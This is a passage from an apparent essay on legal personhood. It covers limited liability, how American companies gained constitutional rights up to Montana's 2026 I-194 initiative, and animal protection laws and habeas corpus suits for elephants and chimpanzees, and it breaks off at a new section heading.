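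This is too strong as history. Britain had companies with thousands of shareholders before 1855, and Hansmann and Kraakman note that Massachusetts did not obviously lag in industry behind neighbouring states that limited liability earlier. Opinion at the time was also divided. Weinstein reports that in 1854 *The Economist* held that companies could get the same benefits by contract. By 1926, however, it ranked the unknown inventor of limited liability with James Watt.

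A better defence of limited liability is that it protects small investors. In 1985 the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel pointed out that under joint and several liability, someone who invests a few hundred dollars could owe billions. Each new shareholding would add to the risk, so people could not safely spread their savings over many companies. They would also have to keep track of how rich the other shareholders were, since the rich ones would have to pay what the others could not. Limited liability removes both problems and lets strangers trade shares at a single price.

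Hansmann and Kraakman argued for the proportional rule in 1991. It caps each investor's share of the loss, regardless of the others' wealth. They would apply it only to future claims for accidents and similar wrongs. To stop shareholders from selling as soon as disaster struck, they would hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims sued or when managers learned that suits were very likely, whichever came first. They expected that ordinary investors would seldom have to pay. The rule would mainly affect parent companies and the owners of small firms, most of whom would buy more insurance.

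In 1992, Joseph Grundfest replied that the capital markets would find ways around the rule, for instance by moving risky shares to holders whom American courts could not reach. Janet Cooper Alexander replied the same year that the rule would fail if a state tried it alone, because courts have limited power over out-of-state shareholders, although a federal law might work. Hansmann and Kraakman answered both, and in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* they remarked that neither critic had relied on the traditional case for limited liability.

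That was a fair point, but the practical objections are serious. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) acknowledges that collecting from the shareholders of a large company could take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. LoPucki would instead make only the people who control a company liable for the harm it does, whether or not they own shares. Passive investors would keep their protection. A controller who wanted to do business in the United States would have to accept the authority of American courts. *Incorporating Responsibility* proposes making the state that incorporates a business responsible for it. Victims could then recover while investors stayed protected, but taxpayers would carry the risk.

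Nobody has a reliable figure for what limited liability costs victims. LoPucki cites an estimate by the legal scholar Michael Simkovic that American business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to third parties in 2017, about 20% of national output. The estimate includes risk as well as actual losses, so it isn't a total of unpaid judgments. Older evidence suggests a smaller cost. An underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that only about 100 claims a year used up the full cover on its roughly 350,000 business policies.

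The Aetna figure probably understates the problem, because victims settle for less when they know there is little to collect, as Maryland did after the Dali destroyed the Key Bridge. But it is hard to see how unpaid accident claims could make up most of a loss as large as Simkovic estimates.

The case for change is strongest where one company owns another. A parent company doesn't need limited liability to spread its savings or trade shares with strangers, and it usually has the power to prevent the harm. Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that courts have better reason to pursue parent companies than individual investors. Akey and Appel found that protecting parent companies from liability increased pollution.

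### Minimum capital, compulsory insurance and piercing the veil

Lawmakers have mostly kept limited liability and tried to contain its effects. One method is to require minimum capital, an idea that also appears in Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI. Germany requires €25,000 for an ordinary private company. The founders must put the money in, but the company can spend or lose it in the normal course of business, so it may be gone by the time someone is hurt.

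Founders can also avoid a minimum capital requirement by incorporating in another country. In *Centros* (1999), the European Union's highest court let a Danish couple run a business in Denmark through an English company and so avoid Denmark's minimum of 200,000 kroner. Germany has allowed a type of company with a starting capital of one euro since 2008. American law sets no general minimum, and according to LoPucki it doesn't generally require companies to carry liability insurance either.

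Compulsory insurance usually applies to an activity, whatever the legal form of the business. British employers, for example, must carry at least £5 million of cover for injuries to their staff. Insurance gives the victim a solvent payer and the insurer a reason to check the company's safety. It works badly when the required cover is far below the likely harm.

*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) is the standard American example. A taxi injured a pedestrian in New York. William Carlton held shares in ten companies, including the one that owned the taxi. Each company owned only one or two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. New York's highest court ruled that the companies' lack of money was not enough to make Carlton personally liable. It said the legislature could raise the insurance minimum if it was too low.

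In other cases courts disregard the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually want evidence of fraud, or evidence that an owner treated the company's money as their own. Millon describes the doctrine as incoherent and its results as unpredictable, even though lawyers litigate it heavily. A 1991 survey of American cases, which Weinstein cites, found none in which a court had pierced the veil of a publicly traded company to reach its shareholders.

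Clearer rules would be easier to apply but also easier to evade. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that if parent companies were liable for their wholly owned subsidiaries, a parent could escape liability by selling 5% of a subsidiary's shares to outsiders. If managers were liable instead, careful managers might resign, and people with nothing to lose might take their places for a high salary.

Hansmann and Kraakman had more hope for combinations of these remedies, and gave hazardous waste as an example. In the 1970s many small American companies with hardly any capital handled this waste. A 1976 statute required them to have minimum assets or insurance, and courts began to hold their customers, lenders and parent companies liable too under Superfund. The industry came to consist of fewer, larger companies with substantial capital. *Bestfoods* then made it harder to hold parent companies liable,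 and Akey and Appel measured the rise in toxic waste that followed.

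## How companies gained constitutional rights, 1809 to 2026

Incorporation laws let companies own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The US Constitution doesn't mention companies, but *We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) lists freedom of speech, religious liberty, equal protection, jury trial and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights that American companies now hold. Companies won most of these rights in court, without having to persuade the public. They still cannot vote or invoke the right against self-incrimination.

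Judges have justified constitutional rights for companies in two ways. Suppose the police search a bakery company's office without a warrant. A court could hold that the company, as a legal person, has its own right against the search, or it could let the company assert the rights of its members, the people who own it. Winkler argues that courts relied more often on the members' rights, and that treating the company as a separate person usually limited what it could claim. Many critics instead blame corporate personhood for the growth of company rights.

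### The bank's members and the college's charter

The Bank of the United States, the country's most powerful company, brought the first case. Georgia imposed a special tax on the bank, it refused to pay, and state officials took silver from its Savannah office. The bank sued in federal court, which the Constitution opened to disputes between "citizens" of different states. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall held that a corporation was not a citizen, but that the bank could sue because its members were citizens of Pennsylvania. In 1857 the Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans could not be citizens under the same provision.

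*Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) protected corporate charters. New Hampshire's legislature had rewritten Dartmouth's royal charter to bring the college under state control. The Court held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. But Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation has only the properties its charter gives it, and Justice Joseph Story noted that a state could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. Every state then did so by statute or in its constitution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*.

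In the 1830s, under Marshall's successor Roger Taney, the Court refused companies further rights on the ground that a company was a legal person separate from its members. Taney reasoned that a company's contract belonged to the company and not to its members, so the company could not claim the members' rights as citizens.

### Santa Clara and its headnote

The Fourteenth Amendment (1868), meant to protect freed slaves, forbids states from denying "any person" due process or the equal protection of the laws. In the 1880s the Southern Pacific Railroad used it to challenge a California tax on railroads. The company refused to pay and brought more than 60 test cases, as Winkler (2018) recounts in *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement*.

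In one of these cases, in 1882, the company's lawyer was Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had served on the committee that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment. Conkling told the justices that the committee had changed "citizens" to "person" to include companies, and produced an unpublished journal as proof. The historian Howard Jay Graham later found that the committee had used "person" throughout, and called the argument "a deliberate, brazen forgery", according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*. The parties settled before the Court ruled.

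Before the argument in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), according to the court reporter, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that all the justices thought the equal protection clause applied to the railroad companies in the case and did not want to hear argument on the question. The Court then decided the case on a narrower tax question, and its opinion does not discuss whether a company is a person. The reporter put Waite's remark in the headnote, a summary with no legal force, and courts began to cite it as a ruling.

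Two years later, in *Pembina Mining v. Pennsylvania*, Justice Stephen Field wrote that there was "no doubt" that the word "person" covered private corporations, explaining that companies are merely associations of individuals. Even in the leading case on corporate personhood, therefore, the Court based its reasoning partly on the company's members.

### From property to speech and religion

In the early twentieth century, the Supreme Court gave companies property rights but not freedom of conscience or political freedoms. It refused them the right against self-incrimination because a company and the officer who testifies against it are separate legal persons. In 1907 it held that a company had no constitutional right to turn away unwanted customers. Courts in the 1910s also rejected brewers' challenges to limits on corporate money in elections.

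Newspapers and civil rights groups helped break down this division. In 1936 the Court struck down a Louisiana tax on newspapers' advertising revenue, which Senator Huey Long had promoted as a tax on lying. In 1958 it let the NAACP, which was incorporated, refuse to give Alabama its membership list, because disclosure would have exposed members to reprisals. Winkler notes that the justices have rarely distinguished between kinds of corporation, so businesses benefited from these victories too.

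*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) extended free speech to business spending on ballot measures. Massachusetts had barred companies from spending on referendums that did not materially affect their business, and the bank wanted to oppose a personal income tax proposal. The Court ruled for the bank by five votes to four, without deciding whether a company has the same speech rights as a human. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the public has an interest in hearing political speech, whatever its source. William Rehnquist dissented because he thought a state could reasonably fear that perpetual life and limited liability, which it grants to companies for economic reasons, would be dangerous in politics.

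In *Citizens United* (2010), a non-profit corporation wanted to offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton on television just before the 2008 primaries. Federal law forbade corporations and unions to pay for such election messages. Another five-to-four majority struck down the ban. Justice Anthony Kennedy combined Powell's argument about the value of speech with the argument that citizens do not lose their freedom to speak by associating as a corporation. The ruling covered independent spending. It left in place the ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates and upheld disclosure rules.

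*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) was a religious-rights case decided under a federal statute rather than the Constitution, so Congress could reverse it with an ordinary law. Hobby Lobby is a chain of craft stores with more than $3 billion in annual revenue. Its owners, the Green family, objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in the staff health plan. The Court exempted the company from covering them, again by five to four, reasoning that a company's religious rights protect the people who own and control it.

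Winkler objects that the Greens benefit both from being legally separate from their company and from being identified with it. A customer who slips in a store must sue the company, not the Greens, because the law treats them as different people, but the company can claim the Greens' beliefs as its own when it objects to a regulation. The exemption also affected thousands of employees who might not share those beliefs, although the justices thought the government could arrange their coverage another way.

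### What companies' rights have cost others

Winkler cites a scholar's count of the Supreme Court's Fourteenth Amendment cases from 1868 to 1912, which found 312 on the rights of corporations and 28 on the rights of African Americans. That is about 11 corporate cases for every case about the people the amendment was meant to protect. These figures leave out cases about anyone else, so corporate cases made up less than 92% of the total.

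The number of cases is also a poor guide to how often companies won. Winkler writes that the Court overturned laws on minimum wages, collective bargaining, manufacturing restrictions and the weight of bread. But Charles Warren's *The Progressiveness of the United States Supreme Court* (1913) examined more than 500 rulings from 1887 to 1911 and found that fewer than 40 had struck down a state law. The Court would have overturned some laws even if companies had had no rights. The employer who defeated New York's limit on bakers' hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), for instance, was an individual. Winkler adds that lawsuits can deter lawmakers from passing laws even when companies lose, but nobody can count how many laws were prevented this way.

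*Citizens United* is easier to study, because it overturned bans on corporate election spending in about half the states and changed little in the others. Researchers have compared the two groups:

- **Spending.** Douglas Spencer and Abby Wood (2014), in *Citizens United, States Divided*, found that independent spending rose in both groups between 2006 and 2010, but more than twice as much in the states that had lost their bans. Nearly all the new money went through non-profits and political committees, often without disclosure of the donors. The study therefore can't show how much came from companies, and it covers only the first election after the ruling.
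- **Election results.** Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, estimated that the ruling raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house seats by about four percentage points. The comparison assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have moved in parallel. Republicans did unusually well everywhere in 2010, and a stronger swing in the affected states for some other reason would distort the estimate.
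- **Earlier bans.** Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner (2014) studied decades of state elections before the ruling and found that corporate spending bans had little effect on who won. Their data can't show what happened after outside groups began to raise much larger sums.

The evidence that outside spending rose is fairly strong, but the evidence that it changed election results is weaker, and none of these studies measures whether companies got the policies they wanted. Not all of the money is corporate, either. A few months after *Citizens United*, an appeals court relied on it in *SpeechNow* to strike down limits on donations to groups that spend independently. That ruling created super PACs, which can take unlimited sums from rich individuals as well as companies.

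### Why companies need some rights

If companies had no constitutional rights, a government could take a bakery's land for a road without paying, or convict the bakery of a crime without a fair trial. The bakery's owners, staff and customers would bear the loss. The government could also easily censor newspapers, since companies publish most of them. The *New York Times* won the cases that protected criticism of public officials and publication of the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the Vietnam War.

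These examples justify rights to property, a fair procedure and a free press, but they don't settle whether a chain of craft stores needs religious liberty. Winkler suggests that courts should stop basing a company's rights on those of its members and ask which rights it needs as a separate entity. This would probably preserve the protections against seizure and undo *Hobby Lobby*. But the NAACP might also have lost its case under this approach, because it won by asserting its members' rights. A court could avoid that result by distinguishing groups that people join to express their views from businesses in which they invest, though this distinction is hard to apply to newspapers, which are businesses that publish opinion.

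### Montana's attempt to withdraw a power

Opponents of *Citizens United* first tried to overturn it directly. By 2016, 16 states and hundreds of municipalities had endorsed a constitutional amendment, which would need approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Montana defended its 1912 ban on corporate election spending, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2012.

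The Montana Plan, which campaigners launched in 2025, starts from Marshall's statement that a corporation has only the powers in its charter. The first draft, a proposed amendment to the state constitution, would have revoked every company's powers and then granted back only those needed for business (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, found the draft legally insufficient, and the state supreme court agreed in January 2026 (Mabie, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court upholds AG finding that ballot issue is legally insufficient*).

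The campaigners replaced it with an ordinary law, Initiative 194. The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* gives the full text, which works as follows:

1. Companies, non-profits, trusts, partnerships and other "artificial persons" keep every power necessary or convenient for their lawful purposes, except the power to spend on elections or ballot measures.
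2. Any such spending is void. An entity that spends anyway loses the privileges that Montana law gives it, including limited liability.
3. To get them back, it must give up an amount equal to what it spent, promise to comply and meet any further conditions that the state sets.
4. Individuals, political committees and most news publishing are exempt, but companies may not give money to the committees.

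The law also covers companies from other states that spend on Montana elections. However, it can't remove limited liability that another state granted, so this penalty would hurt local companies most. Rich individuals could still finance political committees.

Business groups tried to stop the vote on the Montana Plan, but the Montana Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their case (Drew, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court dismisses constitutionality challenge to 'The Montana Plan' initiative*). Voters approved the initiative by 65% to 34% on November 3, 2026. Opponents sued in federal court that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result (The Free Speech Center, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The plaintiffs include the state Republican committee, which says it will lose contributions it needs to support candidates.

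Knudsen then announced that he would not defend the law because he thinks it infringes free speech (O'Neil 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). The initiative also makes him responsible for enforcing the law. The campaigners have asked to defend it in his place (O’Brien 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban on corporate*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it. Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law in May 2026, which is also in litigation.

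### Limiting powers at creation and rights afterwards

Early legislatures could keep companies out of politics by not giving them the power to take part, without having to prove that corporate spending did harm. New York's 1811 law, for example, limited a company's industry, capital and lifespan. Those limits disappeared mainly because states competed for business. New Jersey relaxed its rules, and others followed. Once a court has recognised a constitutional right, a legislature cannot remove it by majority vote.

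Tom Moore, who designed the plan, argues that Montana is only defining a company's powers. He says *Citizens United* concerned a restriction on companies that already had the power to spend, and that no case requires a state to grant that power. The plaintiffs answer that I-194 is in effect a ban on speech.

The plaintiffs probably have the stronger case under current law. In *Citizens United*, the majority said that a state can't require companies to give up free speech in exchange for the advantages of the corporate form. I-194 describes the absence of spending power as "a condition of state-conferred legal status", and it applies to companies that already exist. Moore's best answer is that states have reserved the power to amend corporate charters since *Dartmouth College*. A court could accept that power in general and still hold that states may not use it to restrict speech. Such a ruling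 would also make it harder to keep any new kind of legal person, including an AI system, out of elections by not granting it the power to spend money on them.

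## Animals: protective laws since 1822 and attempts to let animals sue

Animals have gained nearly all of their legal protection from legislatures, whereas companies won most of their constitutional rights in court. No American court has accepted an animal as a legal person. Animal protection laws put duties on people and leave officials or charities to enforce them. For most of their history these laws have cost little, largely because they exclude most of the animals that people use. Laws that cover farm animals kept in large numbers have raised the price of eggs and pork.

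### Duties without a claim

In 1822 the British Parliament passed a bill by Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and MP, against the cruel treatment of horses, cattle and sheep. Anyone who saw a driver beating a horse could complain on oath to a magistrate. The magistrate could fine the driver between ten shillings and five pounds, and could jail him for up to three months if he didn't pay. Parliament also protected drivers. A prosecutor had to start the case within ten days, and someone who brought a frivolous complaint could owe the driver up to twenty shillings.

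Parliament provided no officials to look for offenders. So in 1824 Martin and others founded the society that is now the RSPCA. It hired its own inspectors and took 63 people to court in its first year. Its donors paid for work the state would normally do, and two centuries later the charity was still bringing most cruelty prosecutions in England and Wales.

The horse, like a dog in Utah today, had no part in enforcing the law and received no money for its injuries. If nobody complained, the driver faced no penalty.

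Later laws require more but keep the same structure. England's Animal Welfare Act of 2006 requires people who keep animals to meet the animals' needs for food, space and company, so an inspector can act before an animal suffers. The purpose of such laws has also changed. American states began to pass cruelty laws in 1821, and Liebman notes that the early ones often aimed to protect public morals and owners' property. Many state laws now protect animals for their own sake, as Utah's does.

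### The animals that the laws leave out

The US Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966 in response to the theft of pets for laboratories. The act set standards of care for dogs, cats, primates, rabbits, hamsters and guinea pigs. Congress extended it in 1970 to other warm-blooded animals, but the Department of Agriculture, which enforces the law, excluded rats, mice and birds by regulation.

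Campaigners challenged the exclusion and won in 1992. Two years later an appeals court threw out the ruling because none of the people who had sued could show that they had suffered the kind of injury the law required. The rats and mice were clearly injured, but they could not sue. In 2000 the department settled another suit by agreeing to write rules for these animals. Congress stopped it from doing so, and in 2002 wrote the exclusion of rats, mice and birds bred for research into the law.

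Laboratories reported using about 800,000 covered animals in 2019. *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* (Carbone, 2021) put the number of rats and mice at 111.5 million a year, more than 99% of all laboratory mammals. Carbone extrapolated from a sample of large institutions, and research groups think the figure is far too high. But even if it were ten times too high, the excluded rodents would outnumber the covered animals by about 14 to one. The rodents have some protection, since laboratories with federal health funding must follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates, but private companies that take no such money don't have to follow it.

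The Animal Welfare Act also leaves out animals raised for food. A federal law of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle and pigs before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply it to poultry, and Americans slaughter more than nine billion chickens a year.

State cruelty laws could fill the gap, but most of them exempt customary farming. Utah's law protects dogs from neglect but does not count livestock as animals if the farmer follows accepted husbandry practices. Such a clause lets the industry set its own standard, because a cage becomes lawful once enough farmers use it. In 2008, New Jersey's highest court struck down a similar exemption. The legislature had asked for "humane" standards, and the court found that officials had approved any routine practice taught at agricultural colleges without checking whether it was humane.

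Animal protection has cost so little largely because of these exclusions. A duty to house 800,000 laboratory animals properly affects a few thousand institutions, whereas extending it to nine billion chickens would affect nearly everyone who buys food.

### Inspections and penalties

Animals covered by the law depend on inspectors to enforce it, and inspectors have often been lenient. In 2010 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that officials had revisited 4,250 dog dealers and breeders with earlier violations and found 2,416 (57%) breaking the law again. A 2014 report by the same office found that the department had cut penalties for research laboratories by an average of 86% from the legal maximum, even in cases where animals had died.

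The government can punish severely when it chooses to. Inspectors cited Envigo, a company that bred beagles for laboratories in Virginia, more than 60 times in less than a year without shutting it down. The Justice Department then sued, and about 4,000 dogs went to new homes in 2022. Two Envigo companies pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay more than $35 million, partly for water pollution. Neither the dogs nor any private citizen could have forced prosecutors to bring the case.

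British farms are rarely inspected either. In *The Enforcement Problem* (2022), the campaign groups Animal Equality and the Animal Law Foundation concluded that officials had inspected fewer than 3% of farms between 2018 and 2021. The groups want stricter enforcement, so they had a reason to stress low numbers, but they got their figures from the authorities.

### More space for hens and pigs

The clearest evidence about the price of stronger rules comes from the European Union and California, where lawmakers did regulate farm animals.

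| Rule | Adopted | In force | Typical or minimum space before | Minimum space after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on barren battery cages | 1999 | 2012 | 450 cm² per hen | 750 cm² per hen, with a nest, perch and litter |
| California's Proposition 12, eggs | 2018 | 2022 | about 430 cm² per hen | about 930 cm² per hen, without cages |
| California's Proposition 12, pork | 2018 | 2024 (planned for 2022) | about 14 sq ft per sow | 24 sq ft per sow |

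EU farmers could not build new battery cages after 2002 and had to stop using the old ones by 2012, though they could still use larger "enriched" cages. The European Commission estimated in 2008 that the change would add less than one euro cent to the cost of an egg. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, so the added cost per hen would be under €3 a year.

The long phase-in kept this cost down because farmers could wear out cages they had already bought. But farmers replace a flock after about 18 months, so roughly eight successive flocks lived in cages that lawmakers had already decided to ban. Some farmers still missed the deadline. The Commission began proceedings against 13 countries in January 2012 because farms there still had illegal cages, and egg prices jumped that spring while late farmers replaced them.

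California voters passed the state's first rules for hens in a 2008 ballot measure, and the legislature extended them to all eggs sold in the state from 2015. *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare, and Production in California* (Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk, 2018) compared actual prices with an estimate of what they would have been without the rules. Eggs cost about 33% more at first and 9% more by the last six months of the study. Shoppers in three Californian markets lost at least $117 million over 22 months. The state's flock became about 35% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

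California voters went further in 2018 by passing Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of eggs, veal and fresh pork from animals kept in tighter housing than it allows, wherever the farm is. Its effect on egg prices is hard to isolate because a severe bird flu outbreak reached American farms about a month after its cage-free rule for hens took effect.

The evidence on pork is better. Before the rules applied, the economists Hanbin Lee, Richard Sexton and Daniel Sumner (2021) predicted in *Voter-Approved Proposition to Raise California Pork Prices* that the affected cuts would cost about 8% more and that consumers would lose some $320 million a year. Hannah Hawkins, Shawn Arita and Seth Meyer (2024), in *Proposition 12 Pork Retail Price Impacts on California Consumers*, found that prices rose by an average of 20% in the first months, and by 41% for pork loin. Few farms had converted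 by then, so the permanent rise may be smaller, as it was with eggs. Higher food prices take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones.

Pig farmers in other states objected that they had to rebuild barns for a law they could not vote on. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), they argued that the burden on interstate trade far exceeded any benefit to California. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge 5–4. Three justices in the majority thought judges have no way to weigh a cost in dollars against a moral benefit and should leave that choice to voters. Others in the majority thought the farmers had not shown a substantial burden.

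The industry has since turned to Congress. Bills in 2021, 2023 and 2025 would have stopped states from regulating how farmers in other states raise animals, and the House Agriculture Committee put similar clauses into its farm bills in 2024 and 2026. The Justice Department also sued California in 2025, arguing that federal egg inspection law overrides the state's rules for hens. Farmers who have paid for larger pens are divided on these efforts, since ending the state rules would also end the premium that Californian shoppers now pay.

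### What the hens gained

A hen in a barren cage can't nest, perch or spread her wings. LayWel, an EU-funded project that compared housing systems, concluded in 2006 that every system except the barren cage could provide satisfactory welfare if the farmer ran it well.

An American study published in 2015 showed that changing hens' housing can improve their welfare in some ways and worsen it in others. The Coalition for Sustainable Egg Supply, a group of egg companies, retailers and researchers, followed two flocks in three kinds of housing on one farm. Hens in the cage-free barn had stronger leg and wing bones and behaved more naturally, but they broke their breastbones more often, and roughly twice as many died as in the barren cages. Cage-free eggs cost 36% more to produce than eggs from barren cages, while eggs from enriched cages cost 13% more.

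The higher death rate may be temporary. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Elsa Negro-Calduch and Wladimir Alonso pooled data on 6,040 flocks in 16 countries for *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (2021). Deaths in cage-free barns fell as farmers gained experience, and in recent years were no higher than in cages. The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group to which Schuck-Paim and Alonso belong, estimates that moving a hen from a barren cage to a cage-free barn spares her at least 275 hours of disabling pain over her laying life. The figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on expert judgements about how much each injury and frustration hurts. The conclusion that the move benefits the hen is more secure, because she gains room for behaviour that matters to her and need not die sooner.

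Enriched cages brought a smaller gain, and about two in five EU hens still live in them. In 2021 the Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on all cages, but it missed the deadline.

### A committee to speak for animals in government

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 gives animals a voice at an earlier stage, while ministers are still making policy. It works in three steps:

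1. An expert committee chooses a government policy and examines whether ministers gave proper regard to its possible harm to animals' welfare.
2. The committee publishes a report, with recommendations if it wishes.
3. The responsible minister must answer in Parliament within three months.

Ministers may reject all of the committee's recommendations, and the committee can't stop a policy or go to court on an animal's behalf. The act places no new duties on farmers or companies, so the only burden is on the time of some experts and officials. During the debates, several members of the House of Lords feared that campaigners would use the committee's reports to challenge policies in court. Ministers would risk such a challenge if they failed to answer a report, but they could meet their duty by answering it and taking no further action.

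The biggest change connected with the act came before the committee started work, when the government added octopuses, crabs and their relatives to the bill. The first draft had covered only vertebrates. The government made the change after a scientific review it had commissioned from the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues found strong evidence in 2021 that octopuses and crabs are sentient. The review also recommended against boiling lobsters alive where another method is feasible, and in December 2025 the government promised guidance against the practice in England. None of the committee's own reports seems to have affected the law as much.

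That is a weak result for the animals, though an advisory body can influence a policy before anyone outside government sees it. The duty to consider requires officials to think about the octopus, but does not require anyone to treat it differently.

### Suits in an animal's name

Campaigners have tried to bypass officials by suing on the animals' behalf. In 2018 the court that had rejected the whales' suit in *Cetacean Community* decided a case about Naruto, a macaque in Indonesia who had photographed himself with a photographer's camera. The animal charity PETA had sued for the copyright on his behalf. As in the whales' case, the court ruled that the Constitution allowed the suit but the relevant statute, here copyright law, did not. PETA had tried to end the case through its own settlement with the photographer, and the judges criticised the charity for using the monkey to pursue its own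 goals.

In a more ordinary claim, supporters of a horse named Justice sued his owner in his name in Oregon for the cost of his future care, after she had pleaded guilty to neglecting him. A state appeals court held in 2022 that a horse is not a legal person and cannot sue. The owner was punished for the crime, but the charity that looked after Justice had to pay for his later treatment.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has instead used *habeas corpus*, an old procedure in which a court orders a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. The procedure suits animals because judges developed it without a statute, so they could in principle extend it themselves, and because someone else can apply on the prisoner's behalf. The group has used it for chimpanzees and elephants, whose mental abilities are unusually well documented. It asks courts to send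 the animals to sanctuaries, since no one could safely release them.

### Happy

Happy, an Asian elephant, was captured when she was about a year old and came to the Bronx Zoo in 1977. Two other elephants fatally injured her first companion, and a later companion fell ill and had to be put down. From 2006 she lived apart from other elephants in an enclosure of about an acre. She was the first elephant to pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its own reflection.

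The Nonhuman Rights Project argued that an animal as self-aware as Happy had a right to liberty, and did not accuse the zoo of breaking any welfare law. It submitted statements from experts on elephants' memory, empathy and grief. The zoo's vets replied that she was healthy, had become distressed during short moves within the zoo, and might suffer serious harm from a longer one.

New York's highest court ruled against her by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) reasoned that habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, however intelligent an animal may be. She added that persons generally take on duties along with rights, and that elephants cannot take on duties. She also noted that the group was asking for a transfer from one lawful confinement to another, whereas New York law normally allows the remedy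 only when the prisoner would go free.

Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, thought it irrelevant whether an elephant is a "person", because courts had used habeas corpus for enslaved people, whom the law treated as property, and for wives and children, who had few rights of their own. The majority called this an "odious comparison". Wilson and the other dissenter, Judge Jenny Rivera, answered that they were comparing the legal position of these people, not their worth. They argued that courts had asked whether a confinement was just even when the person confined was owned or lacked full legal rights.

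The majority's argument from duties is its weakest, since it would also exclude infants. DiFiore tried to avoid that result by comparing species instead of individuals, arguing that humans as a group can take on duties and elephants can't. But this doesn't explain why an individual who can't take on duties should gain or lose a right because of what others of its species can do. Rivera made a similar objection to the majority's main argument, which is in effect that only humans have the right because only humans have had it.

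The majority had a better point about the remedy. Wilson proposed that a trial judge weigh the value of Happy's confinement, to her and to everyone else, against the value of moving her. That resembles a decision about a child's custody more than a ruling that someone is in jail unlawfully. Wilson replied that courts had already used habeas corpus to move children between homes. He would have sent the case back for a full hearing, while Rivera would have ordered Happy's transfer at once.

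### Colorado, Michigan and Hawaii

Other American courts have followed New York. In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five African elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The justices wrote that the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person", according to the ABA Journal. ArcaMax reported that they added a second ground, that even if the elephants were persons, state and federal law allowed zoos to keep them this way. On that reasoning, welfare laws with low standards can work against an animal, because compliance with them makes its confinement lawful.

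The fullest explanation of why lawsuits on behalf of animals fail comes from a case about seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo in Michigan. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that anybody may apply for a prisoner's release, so the Nonhuman Rights Project was entitled to bring the case. But the chimpanzees could not be prisoners, because Michigan inherited English common law, which treated captured animals as property. Ackerman distinguished them from enslaved people, who were persons wrongly treated as property. Ackerman also rejected an exception for intelligent animals because it would have "no natural stopping point", since even a dog can tell a deliberate kick from an accidental one.

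On July 17, 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, objecting that Ackerman had relied on an eighteenth-century jurist's reading of the Book of Genesis and on two nineteenth-century cases about who owns animals, neither of which concerned habeas corpus. She also rejected Ackerman's version of the argument from duties, which would exclude people too young or too ill to make decisions. In August, the Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider. Its *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) points out that a Hawaiian court had already relied on Ackerman's opinion.

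That case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. The Hawaiʻi Intermediate Court of Appeals (2026) ruled against them in January on three grounds: elephants are not persons, a state statute has replaced the common-law form of habeas corpus, and the common-law form covered only persons anyway. The second ground would defeat any attempt to have judges extend the procedure. New York's judges, by contrast, had held that under their state's law the legislature can't cut back the common-law remedy.

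Hawaii's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. According to the Hawaiʻi State Judiciary, the questions are whether the statute replaced the common law and, if it did not, whether the common law covers animals such as elephants. Eugene Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, voted in 2018 not to hear a chimpanzee's appeal, but wrote that courts would eventually have to face the issue. In October, Fahey (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, urged Hawaii's justices to side with the elephants. The court heard argument in November, as Ladao (2026) reported in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, and had not ruled by early December.

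### Cecilia and Estrellita

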